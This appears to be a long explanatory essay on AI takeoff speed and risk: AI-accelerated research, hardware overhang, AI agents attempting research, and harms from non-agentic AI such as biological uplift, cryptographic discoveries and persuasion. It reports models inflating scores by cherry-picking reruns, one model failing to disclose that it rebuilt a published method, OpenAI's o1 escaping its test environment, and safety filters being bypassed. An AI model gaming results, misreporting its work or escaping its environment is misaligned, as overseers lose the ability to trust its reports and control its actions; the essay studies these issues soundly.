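If AI multiplies labour by some factor and the company multiplies its research computing by the same factor, progress speeds up by that factor too. Researchers then need a much smaller speed-up, as the table shows. The table leaves out Cotra's last step, the extra labour needed as ideas get harder to find.

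| Speed-up in software progress | Labour needed, Cotra's equal weights | Labour needed, Greenblatt's weights | Labour needed if research computing rises equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4 times | 3.5 times | 2 times |
| 2.5 times | 6.3 times | 5.3 times | 2.5 times |
| 3 times | 9 times | 7.4 times | 3 times |

The last column is close to Kwa's estimate from the code. By the same formula, labour accounts for 55 per cent of the credit and research computing for 45 per cent. Tadepalli gets AI's share of the acceleration below half by multiplying METR's 80 per cent by labour's 55 per cent, which gives about 44 per cent.

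METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in the number of chips used for experiments. Tadepalli's argument shows that Anthropic had a strong reason to give its researchers more of these chips, but whether it gave them an extra 2.5- to 3-fold increase is unknown. Kwa estimates that computing power grows about threefold a year. If research computing was already growing at that rate, a further increase of that size would have put Anthropic nearly a year ahead of its own trend. It would have had to find the extra chips while also training larger models and serving many more customers.

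The two sides also define AI's share slightly differently. If the company bought extra chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, one could credit AI with both the extra labour and the chips, since neither would have been there without it. But Tadepalli's division is more useful for assessing a software intelligence explosion, because the part of the speed-up that came from extra chips could not keep repeating as quickly as software can improve.

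### Discoveries outside the companies

If AI makes research much faster, the effect should eventually be visible outside AI companies. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) used AI agents to gather public records of discoveries in security, mathematics and algorithms, to examine whether the pace changed around January 2026.

The clearest change was in software vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could use. These are the numbers disclosed for four large projects or suppliers:

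| Software | All of 2025 | Part of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| cURL, which transfers data | 9 | 36 by 24 June |
| OpenSSL, which encrypts connections | 6 | 39 by 5 August |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August |

The number of reported flaws grew by 45 per cent in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while the number that attackers are known to have used grew by 10 per cent. The rise in reports therefore doesn't mean that attackers did proportionally more harm, although attacks can come months after a flaw is discovered.

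In mathematics, METR found some acceleration but had trouble measuring it. The number of new combinatorics papers posted each month nearly doubled between January and July 2026, though this may be a poor measure of their value. AI had also helped to solve three problems from well-known lists. This part of the study is now out of date, because by the end of November AI had played a large part in solving two of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000, Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven by August 2026.

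The records for algorithms matter most to the self-improvement loop, and none of the seven that METR examined had clearly begun to improve faster. In a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, AI made five contributions that together produced only a small part of the total gain. In another contest, AI cut the record time for training an image classifier by about 23 per cent, but people had made gains as large before. The chess program Stockfish kept improving at about its usual rate.

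METR calls this something of a puzzle. Companies may keep their best algorithms secret, and Anthropic has limited how much its public models help with building leading AI systems. People have also spent a lot of money using AI to find security flaws, and perhaps much less using it in public programming contests. Another likely reason is that the easy gains in the language-model contest are gone. It continues work that had already cut training time about 700-fold since 2019, whereas Anthropic's test starts with a program that nobody has tuned. A model can make Anthropic's program 52 times as fast and still find little to improve in the contest's. Real AI research includes both new code that is easy to speed up and old methods that thousands of people have already refined.

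### A faster pace or an accelerating one?

In late 2025, some sceptics claimed that every test of self-improvement reaches a plateau. That may well be true of an agent that only rewrites the tools around a fixed model, as Ord expects. But the plateau has risen with each generation of models, from 3 times to 52 times on Anthropic's test in less than a year. The sceptics can still point out that people built each of those generations. No public test has shown AI producing a series of better successors by itself. Controlled tests of AI doing original research have had mixed results.

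AI can speed up research without starting a self-reinforcing loop. Suppose progress is now twice as fast as before. If AI's help only offsets the growing difficulty of research, the pace stays at that level, whereas in a self-reinforcing loop it keeps rising. In the second row below, the pace is assumed to double every six months.

| Years of progress at the old pace | First year | Second year | Third year |
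|---|---|---|---|
| One-off speed-up | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Self-strengthening loop | 3 | 12 | 48 |

The difference is enormous by the third year but hard to see in the first, when both totals fall within the range of 1.3 to 3 that METR would not find surprising. METR compared the average rates before and after October 2025. The comparison is good evidence of a faster pace at Anthropic, but it doesn't show whether the pace was still rising by October 2026.

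AI's help has kept growing. Anthropic's code output per person was 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Staff estimates of their own speed-up rose from 4 times in March to about 12 times in the autumn, although the two figures come from different surveys or conversations and aren't strictly comparable. This growth could reflect a strengthening feedback loop, but by Cotra's own reasoning AI has to help more each month just to keep progress at its new rate. One would also expect growing help and a steady pace if harder problems were absorbing the extra labour.

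METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic removed the details. Better public data could settle some of this. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how much of the company's AI research is done by AI and how the company divides its computing power. Together with regular scores for the company's internal models, those figures would make Tadepalli's explanation testable. If progress kept speeding up while research computing stayed on its old trend, the speedup would be much harder to explain without a self-reinforcing loop.

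## Could today's AI invent an architecture that surpasses it?

Even if transformers stall below superhuman level, AI built on them could help researchers find something better, and progress might then be much faster or slower than before. In *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), Steven Byrnes, an AI-safety researcher who studies the brain, predicts that language models will never become superintelligent but that a brain-like learning algorithm will. He guessed it would arrive in 5 to 25 years. He thinks a small group could then take it from seemingly irrelevant to superhuman in two years at most, possibly in a single training run.

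Those two years begin well before human level, so most of that range would count as a fast takeoff. Unlike Good and Yudkowsky, Byrnes doesn't think the takeoff would depend on AI improving itself. He argues that by the time a brain-like AI was good enough to do AI research, it would already be good at nearly everything else.

### The case for a better algorithm

Byrnes argues briefly that language models will stall because they get almost all their power from imitating human text, so existing human knowledge sets a natural ceiling. The proofs of autumn 2026 refute this for mathematics. But he also sets a much harder test, in which an AI must write a business plan, found a company and build it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue with no human help. Today's models would almost certainly fail, since none that Hong tested met even Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

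Byrnes points to the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, as evidence that something better is possible. It has about 100 million similar units, and he thinks they all run much the same learning algorithm, which starts out nearly blank. The instructions for building the cortex have to fit in the genome. Yet people with this design invented farming, science and rockets, none of which their ancestors needed on the savannah. Byrnes concludes that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that language models lack.

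The brain proves that a very capable learning algorithm exists, but it doesn't prove that deep learning lacks that algorithm's main ingredients. One commenter on the essay cites the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who thinks machine learning has "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". The commenter adds that several alternatives to the transformer have matched it without clearly beating it, which suggests that all these architectures share a bottleneck and that most gains come from scale.

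### Chips that already exist

Byrnes also thinks the new algorithm will need very little computing power. He guesses that one gaming graphics card could train a human-level AI from scratch and run it at human speed. Training would take roughly 2 × 10²² calculations, about a thousandth of the 2 × 10²⁵ used for GPT-4. Ten of Nvidia's H100 chips, each doing about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, could finish in a little over three weeks.

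Memory is one reason to doubt this. The human brain has roughly 100 trillion connections between neurons, and storing one byte for each would take about 3,000 times the memory of a top gaming graphics card. Byrnes is right only if a good program needs far fewer stored numbers than the brain has connections, and nobody knows whether it does.

If he is even roughly right, AI companies already own far more chips than the new algorithm needs. Bostrom called such unused capacity a hardware overhang, and it can turn a single discovery into a sudden jump in capability. Ryan Greenblatt, in a comment on Byrnes's essay, estimates from the history of Go programs that going from skilled human to strongly superhuman play took 30 to 300 times as much computing power. Suppose the figure for general intelligence is 100. A team that already uses every chip it can get would need two years to make up that factor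 through better algorithms, if they became ten times as efficient each year. But a team that developed its algorithm on ten chips could rent 10,000 and get a thousandfold increase at once.

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, a 2018 forum essay, calls a hardware overhang implausible because developers with a promising design would already be running it on the best hardware. This objection is good if everyone can see which design is promising, but weaker if, as Byrnes expects, the winning design looks like a minor research topic until shortly before it succeeds, while the chips are being used for language models.

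Greenblatt's stronger objection is that the first working version of a new algorithm will probably be inefficient, perhaps needing 1,000 times the computation a human brain does in a lifetime. Someone with a huge cluster could therefore automate much of AI research with it more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. In that case, the spare chips would make inefficient early versions useful sooner, but the rest of the takeoff would have to wait for better algorithms or more chips.

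A stall in language models would make an overhang more likely. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten agreed with its author that researchers won't put their full effort into finding a new paradigm until scaling stalls. By then companies would have even more chips, and fewer good reasons to use them for bigger language models.

### One missing piece, or twenty?

Spare chips are no use without the right algorithm. Byrnes thinks getting from the first impressive brain-like AI to superintelligence might take 0 to 30 person-years of research, whereas the scenario in *AI 2027* takes millions. Bostrom had similarly argued that if programmers lack one key insight for a long time, AI might "leapfrog from below to radically above human level" when they find it.

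The 2018 critique replies that intelligence is far too complex to depend on one insight, because a mind needs many subsystems that engineers can get to work together only by trial and error. It also points out that AI has improved slowly but steadily for sixty years. Christiano adds that people usually discover key insights long before they need them, or find a weak version and improve it over many years. He thinks the best counterexample is nuclear weapons, because there is a huge gap between chemical and nuclear energy.

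But Bostrom's argument can hold even if intelligence has many parts, as long as only one is missing when the others are ready. How much that last part adds depends on how the parts combine. If ability is the sum of twenty equal parts, the last one supplies 5 per cent of the total. If ability is more like a product, a system with nineteen excellent parts and one useless one can do almost nothing, and fixing the useless part makes the system highly capable.

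Evolution is evidence that the innovations' benefits add up. One of Byrnes's readers argued that because evolution works through small changes, each of twenty innovations in the brain should have been useful before the later ones existed. An AI with only some of them might be very expensive to run, or no better than an unskilled person, and finding the rest could take years. Another reader answered that engineers needn't follow evolution's order. Inventors developed the steam engine through a series of cruder working engines, but if someone copies a modern one piece by piece, it may not run until the last piece is in place.

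Byrnes argues that people would notice a brain-like AI only when it was nearly finished, because until then it would look useless compared with existing language models. Greenblatt thinks developers would get useful results earlier by combining an incomplete version with a language model or training it on human examples. Byrnes expects such imitation to hinder the AI's learning, since a person who hears something puzzling learns more by asking what it means than by repeating it.

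Go partly supports both of them. Within one training run, a version of AlphaGo Zero went from about the level of the thousandth-best human player to above the best in roughly 25 hours. But Go programs as a whole took many years to pass through the human range, with some help from imitating human games. The longer history is the better guide to takeoff, because a new system's lead over the ones people already have is what matters.

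The single-insight argument may apply better to language models. If the main thing they lack is the ability to keep learning from months of work, a method for adding it could improve models that already run on enormous numbers of chips. Byrnes believes nobody can turn language models into real continual learners. If he is wrong, the jump could come from a large company instead of a small group with an obscure algorithm.

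### Agents as inventors

Byrnes expects language models to help find the new algorithm only the way search engines and programming libraries do. That now looks like an underestimate. In 2025 he used the Riemann hypothesis to illustrate how a simple idea might escape people for a long time, and the next year Alpöge proved the hypothesis with a lot of help from Claude. But even AI companies describe a more limited role for their models in AI research. According to The Decoder, Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude could handle the incremental work between major paradigm shifts.

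*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test of whether GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 could invent a training method to match one that people had recently published. The published method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), lets a model teach itself from its previous mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper or had internet access. Each got 3,000 hours of GPU time and a strong older method to beat.

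On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's improvement. But it made training much slower, and over a similar training time it achieved only 15 per cent, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". If scores vary at random, the best of 20 runs is typically almost two standard deviations above the average, so a useless method can look good.

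Newer models came out before Epoch AI finished, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, but didn't mention this in its write-up. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it, but gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original, nor did Fable 5 when Epoch AI gave it the paper. These models therefore had trouble both thinking of a new idea and making a known one work.

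The comparison is harsh in one way, because SDPO is one success in a field where many ideas fail, and many human researchers would also have failed to match it on demand.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents a task with no fixed score to improve. They took research questions from two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and time on graphics chips. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a table of data no longer resembles the data a model learned from. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agents' work as they would a submission to a leading AI conference.

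The agents reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no help. The authors still rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents' first ideas resembled the authors' own, but the agents tested them on small or artificial data sets and dropped them too soon. The agent working on data tables ruled out six approaches in 14 hours. It never changed direction after that, although it had more than 100 hours left, and it ended up arguing that no such detector could exist. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, both agents added caveats instead of starting again. Neither agent spent half of its budget for model use.

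Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second task with GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed in much the same way, although it did use real-world data. Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. Some of the study's leaders also disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into superintelligence. But the AI reviewer built into the agents' own setup never accepted a draft either. The study is also relevant to Epoch AI's result for Fable 5, because Kirgis and colleagues note that Anthropic had deliberately limited that model's abilities in frontier AI research.

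Opus 4.8 does far better when it has a score to raise. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had it develop training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour that benchmarks can measure, such as deception. Its best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Giving it human ideas to start from didn't help.

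Getting a paper past reviewers is weaker evidence of invention. In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, Clune (2026) reports that a system called The AI Scientist wrote a manuscript that passed the first round of review at a conference workshop, which accepted 70 per cent of submissions. The system's developers entered three manuscripts and one passed, according to Kirgis and colleagues' survey of earlier work. At that acceptance rate, three average papers would have a 97 per cent chance of at least one acceptance.

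### Recognising a better architecture

Today's agents can carry out research, but they are poor at judging it. They can produce some new ideas. OpenAI's model, for example, proved the local smoothing conjecture with a new auxiliary equation, and Lean could check the result. A new architecture is much harder to check because its first version will probably do worse than transformers, which people have spent years refining, and it may outperform them only in a large training run. An agent that abandons its most ambitious ideas after one small failure would discard such an architecture.

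Large numbers of agents could make up for some of this. At 3,000 chip-hours per attempt, a company with a million chips could make 10,000 attempts in 30 hours. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding something important, the chance of at least one success would be 63 per cent. But someone would have to find that success among thousands of failures with exaggerated write-ups. Testing an architecture that works well only at large scale would also take far more than 3,000 chip-hours.

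Tests of newer models' judgement are still at an early stage. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* reports that in November 2026 five models fell below the target on 25 machine-learning research challenges. Agents had 12 hours and had to design their own experiments and measures of success.

### Old theses and old trends

If AI did find a better architecture, whether the forum post's two theses were true would depend on what it found. A superintelligence built on another kind of deep network, such as LeCun's, would refute the weak thesis that deep learning won't be enough. Brain-like AI might also count as deep learning, since Byrnes describes the cortex as a largely uniform learning algorithm that starts from random values, which is close to the post's definition of deep learning. The strong thesis would be true only if the new architecture contained no deep learning. Even then, language models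 could have led directly to superintelligence by inventing that architecture.

A new architecture would also make past trends a poorer guide to takeoff speed. The scaling formula and METR's time horizons describe language models, and the estimates of r come from research on existing methods. Other designs turn computing power into performance at different rates, as Byrnes illustrates with an early comparison of transformers and older LSTM networks. A new algorithm could start worse than today's models but improve much faster, so extending the trend for today's models wouldn't show when it would overtake them. If ten chips were enough to train it, data-centre spending would give no warning either.

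Language models took about five years to go from their beginnings in 2018 to GPT-4. Byrnes thinks a successor could be quicker, because the data centres and a large pool of experts already exist. The reasoning models of 2024 are a milder precedent, in which a new training method brought a jump in performance and a steeper trend that existing benchmarks could measure. Today's agents are more likely to produce another change like that than the breakthrough Byrnes expects, because they are better at raising a score than at staying with an unproven idea. That breakthrough would more probably come from people, and the usual measures might not show it until the takeoff had begun.

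## Can AI that pursues no goals of its own cause serious harm?

AI can do serious damage without being superhuman or acting by itself. A chatbot that answers questions or a model that designs molecules only produces output, which people then act on. But people can use that output to hurt others, or trust it when it is wrong. This can lead to serious damage in four main ways.

| Route | What the system produces | What has to happen before anyone is hurt |
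|---|---|---|
| Help for an attacker | Explanations, plans and advice when something goes wrong | Someone who wants to do harm gets the materials and carries out the plan |
| Hazardous discovery | A toxic molecule, or a way to break a code | Someone makes or uses it before others can defend against it |
| Persuasion and dependence | Conversation | People change what they believe or do, or come to rely on the system emotionally |
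| Shared errors | Advice, scores and forecasts | Many institutions act on the same mistake |

### Novices in the laboratory

Biology gets the most attention because a pathogen can spread by itself, far beyond the people an attacker could reach directly. Researchers measure the danger as uplift, meaning how much better people do with AI than with the internet alone.

AI greatly improves novices' performance on biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave difficult biology problems to 57 people with little or no experience of complex experiments, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those who could use AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those who couldn't, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.63 to 6.87. They also beat experts on three of the four sets of questions that experts had tried, though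 the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so the novices weren't making full use of the models.

AI also helps novices write instructions for laboratory work. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. For example, if 20 per cent of the internet-only group had succeeded, about 54 per cent of the group with AI would have.

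Following a protocol takes manual skill as well as knowledge. In the summer of 2025, the largest public trial of laboratory work randomly assigned 153 near-beginners to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models with their safety filters off (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). For eight weeks, they worked without teachers on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence.

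Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. So few people finished that even ten completions with AI, double the number without it, could easily have been due to chance. Across all tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, more people reached the step with AI than without it. Both groups still named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

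The result seemed to fit the premise of a 2025 pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, that untrained people usually lack skill more than knowledge. But Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks and found that the models had often given bad advice. In one task, participants had to choose materials at a computer before doing anything by hand. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, of whom 12 (21 per cent) finished the task. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used the right materials and the right method, so the success rate for the manual part could be as high as 41 per cent.

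Some of the people who chose wrongly might also have failed at the manual part. But models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so the trial is weak evidence of what a beginner could do with a current model.

Evidence on planning is mixed as well. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty et al., 2026), 527 novices wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, using either a search engine or a model that Amazon was testing before release. Experts graded the plans without knowing which had AI help. Uplift from the AI counted as material only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the grading scale, both for new plans and for revisions of old ones. Only the radiological plans met this threshold, and they no longer did after Amazon changed the model's training and filters.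 In biology, the experts rated 19 per cent of the AI's instruction as expert-level, but the plans weren't materially better. The grades are expert estimates, since nobody carried out the plans.

Some developers compare a new model with an existing one instead of with the internet. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial of whether Beam helped a novice with planning more than Kimi K3 did. The trial was too small to produce a statistically significant result, and Reflection has only begun laboratory trials. Comparisons with the previous model can also hide a gradual increase in risk. If each of six successive models made an attacker 20 per cent more likely to succeed, no single release would look alarming, but together they would nearly triple the attacker's chances.

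Anthropic's judgement is more worrying than the published trials. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 concludes, with some uncertainty, that the underlying model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. The company doesn't think the model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

Trials with novices may miss the people who gain most from AI. A trained biologist can spot bad advice and already knows how to handle the equipment. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview on planning tasks, biologists with PhDs scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 with only the internet, though none of their plans was fully workable. No public laboratory trial seems to have compared experienced people with and without AI.

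Even modest help from AI matters if many people attempt an attack. Suppose that 1,000 people a year attempted a biological attack and each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing an epidemic. Over twenty years, the chance of at least one epidemic would be about 18 per cent. If AI made each attempt four times as likely to succeed, that chance would rise to about 55 per cent. These figures are invented, and the real number of attempts is probably much lower, but AI could also increase that number by making success seem possible.

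Safety filters reduce this risk. The UK AI Security Institute found that experts needed 40 times as much effort to get round one model's filters as those of a model released six months earlier. But the institute found ways past the filters of every system it tested. Nearly 90 per cent of Zhang and colleagues' participants also reported little difficulty getting sensitive information. People can also remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded.

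### Dangerous discoveries

A design system can also produce hazards that nobody knew about. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina et al., 2022) describes an experiment with a company's drug-discovery model, which normally avoided toxic molecules. When the researchers had it search for toxic molecules instead, it proposed about 40,000 within six hours. Some were known chemical weapons, and others were new molecules that the model predicted would be just as deadly.

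The researchers made none of the 40,000 molecules, so nobody knows how many of the predictions were right. The number is also less frightening than it sounds, because an attacker who can't make a known poison gains little from a list of new ones. The experiment did show that a useful design tool can become a hazardous one with very little extra work, and that the tool needn't be generally intelligent.

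People can also overstate how new an AI's designs are. In work published in *Science* in 2026, Samuel King and colleagues used a model trained on genetic sequences to design bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. In *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?* (2026), the blogger eukaryote compares this to training a model on many copies of a famous poem, giving it the opening lines, and being impressed when it writes something very similar. On this view, the model hadn't learned to invent viruses, but eukaryote still wants this research to stop.

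In cryptography, knowledge alone can be dangerous. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers of results about lattice cryptography that an internal Claude model had found. Lattice cryptography relies on hard problems about grids of points in many dimensions, and governments are adopting it because quantum computers could break older methods. Three papers support the security of some lattice systems. The fourth gives a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, which grows far more slowly than exponential time. For a problem of size 1,000, an exponential method might need 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, or about 10³⁰¹, while a quasi-polynomial method might need 1,000¹⁰, or 10³⁰.

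A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026) that the algorithm doesn't break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the American lattice-based standards. The panel expects the attack to improve but still advises organisations to move to these standards. The discovery hasn't led to any known damage.

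A slightly stronger result could have been very harmful, even though the AI would only have had to write a paper. Anyone with a suitable quantum computer could have read messages they had recorded years before, and it takes years to replace encryption software around the world. How much harm a discovery like this does depends largely on who gets it first and how long they keep it secret.

### Persuasion and dependence

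AI can change people's political opinions in a single conversation. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27 per cent. A 51 per cent increase would turn an 8-point shift in opinion into one of about 12 points. Both methods had larger effects than making the model bigger or tailoring its arguments to each person.

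A campaign therefore wouldn't need the most advanced model. The methods worked by getting the models to include more information in their arguments, but they also made the models less accurate. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on political behaviour as well as attitudes.

But people in these experiments agree to discuss an issue. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) tested something closer to secret propaganda, in which a chatbot worked arguments about universal basic income into people's everyday use of it. The researchers tried to expose participants to as many of these arguments as possible, but participants' views barely moved. A single open conversation had ten times the effect, at 0.36 standard deviations. That would move someone from the 50th percentile of opinion to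 about the 64th, compared with about the 51st for the secret version.

Real influence campaigns have had similarly limited results. The Record reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (October 2026) that Russian operators had used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, and that some of their claims spread far enough for officials to deny them. The Russian operators also ran a front research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently didn't know who they were working for. The Iranian operators got nearly 100 articles published or republished under the names of seven invented journalists, but their AI-written comments on social media seemed to attract little attention. In both campaigns, AI made content easier to produce, but people still had to find an audience for it.

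A small effect could still decide a close election. If a tenth of voters had a persuasive conversation with an AI and one in twenty of those switched to the candidate it favored, the gap between two candidates would move by one percentage point. The opposing campaign can use AI as well, which would cancel some of the effect. A company whose chatbot has most of the audience would be harder to counter.

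Dependence is a different kind of harm, because nobody has to intend it. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings and want users to come back, so a chatbot can learn to agree with someone who needs to hear a different opinion. The UK AI Security Institute reports that more than a third of people in the UK have used AI for emotional support or social interaction, though for most of them this may be harmless or even helpful.

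The most serious accusations have been against Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters. Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (October 2026) reports that the company had faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users. A lawsuit doesn't prove that a chatbot caused a death, and a few cases can't show how common such harm is. But even a very low rate can mean many victims. If a billion people used chatbots and one in a million were seriously harmed, that would be 1,000 people.

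### When many institutions make the same mistake

Copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes, whereas people's mistakes vary. Suppose that 1,000 banks each have a 1 per cent chance of badly misjudging a new kind of loan. If they judge it separately, about 10 will typically get it wrong, and the other 990 can absorb the losses. If they all rely on the same model, there is a 99 per cent chance that none gets it wrong and a 1 per cent chance that they all do. The average number of failures is 10 either way, but only the shared model could bring down the whole banking system.

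Checking the output helps less than one might expect. If a model is right 99.5 per cent of the time, its checker sees 199 good answers for every bad one, which makes it hard to stay alert. Staff who no longer do the work themselves may also lose the skill to notice mistakes.

There is little direct evidence for this route, and no well-documented case of AI causing a large disaster this way. In a small example from the trial by Hong and colleagues, 27 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials for one task used the wrong ones, often after bad advice from the models.

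Ordinary software with no goals of its own has already caused serious harm. From 1999, the British Post Office relied on an accounting program called Horizon that sometimes showed money missing from local branches when none was. Courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in those branches, and Parliament overturned most of the convictions in 2024. Horizon only reported numbers, and it did harm because officials and judges believed it over the people it seemed to incriminate.

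### Proposals to keep AI from acting

Some researchers think that developers could get most of the benefits of advanced AI without building agents. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) expects a large collection of services, each doing a particular kind of task, and objects to imagining a superintelligence as a single mind with its own goals. One service might translate, another design circuits and a third test the designs. Together, the services could do anything a general intelligence could, because some of them would develop new services whenever people needed them.

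Agents would exist in this world, but a passage quoted in *Comprehensive AI Services* describes them as "a class of service-providing products" and not as necessary for progress. Drexler's scheme doesn't require progress to be slow, either. His 2019 workshop slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, describe research and development as "a bunch of tasks to automate", and automating it as leading to recursive improvement. A fast takeoff could therefore happen without any single AI pursuing it as a goal, as long as people kept using the services to build better ones.

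In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues warn that today's training methods can produce agents that deceive people or try to preserve themselves. They propose a non-agentic "Scientist AI" that would explain the world instead of acting in it. It would give a probability to each of many possible explanations of the evidence, so its answers would reflect its uncertainty.

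They also suggest using this system as a guardrail for agents that other people build. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance of harm, and software would block the action if the chance was too high. Suppose it gives a 70 per cent probability to a theory that the action is perfectly safe, 20 per cent to a theory that it has a 5 per cent chance of causing harm, and 10 per cent to a theory that it has a 60 per cent chance. The overall chance of harm is 7 per cent. A system that considered only the most likely theory would estimate it at zero.

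Both proposals mainly address AI that acts against people's wishes, and do much less about the four routes above. An honest scientific adviser with no goals of its own would be very useful to someone planning an attack, unless its developer also controlled who could ask it which questions. Institutions might rely on it even more heavily because it was usually right.

A world with only non-agentic AI could therefore still suffer a catastrophe. The most likely one is probably an epidemic that people start with AI's help, since a pathogen can keep spreading without further human effort. The other routes could do a great deal of damage, but it is harder to see how they would kill millions of people. No AI in this world would pursue a harmful plan of its own, so people would have to carry out each attack or act on each bad answer, which would give others more chances to intervene.

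### Why tools turn into agents

The main objection to these proposals is that people won't stick to them. Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that AI systems limited to advising people will be less intelligent, efficient and valuable than systems that act.

Requiring a person to approve each step makes an AI much slower. An AI that needs one second per step can finish a 1,000-step task in about 17 minutes. If a person spends 30 seconds approving each step, the same task takes more than eight and a half hours. A company that removes the approvals will beat one that keeps them, at least until something goes wrong. And a person who approves 1,000 steps in a row probably isn't reading them carefully, so even with approvals, the system may in practice be an agent.

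Gwern's point about intelligence is that an agent can choose which experiment to run or which file to open, and then learn from the result, while a system that only predicts must learn from the data it is given. That is why Gwern writes that "all problems are reinforcement-learning problems". The history of language models only partly supports this. They gained most of their knowledge by predicting text, but reinforcement learning and tool use then made them much better at long tasks.

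*Tools want to become agents* adds that if someone asks a very capable tool for the best plan, the plan may have the tool do the work itself, because the tool is one of its owner's resources and possibly the most powerful. This can happen even if the tool has no goals of its own.

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, says that AI laboratories are making their systems agentic because users want it and it makes business sense. It also argues that training AI to solve harder problems tends to make it behave more like an agent, whatever its developers intended. It gives the example of OpenAI's o1 model getting out of its test environment to repair a broken test.

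Turning a model that answers questions into one that acts requires no new training, only a short program that runs the model's commands and returns the results to it. According to the UK AI Security Institute, the best of the more elaborate versions of this program in late 2024 raised the average success rate on a set of software tasks by almost 40 per cent compared with a minimal version. A developer can prevent people from using its model this way by controlling access to it, but not once they can run the model on their own computers.

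Some AI systems can therefore remain non-agentic, but the world as a whole probably won't limit itself to such systems. A developer loses little by leaving web browsing out of a model that only designs proteins. A laboratory could also keep its most dangerous model from acting and let only a few people question it. General assistants are different, because the ability to act is much of what customers pay for. Even if every leading company agreed to sell only systems that answer questions, the agreement would hold only until someone released a good enough open model. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that open models are just four to eight months behind the best closed ones.

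## How dangerous are AI agents that fall short of superintelligence?

Unlike a chatbot, an AI agent can carry out an attack by itself, possibly without anyone asking it to. The danger depends on how much agents of roughly human ability could achieve, and on whether people would notice in time to stop them.

### Speed, copies and coordination

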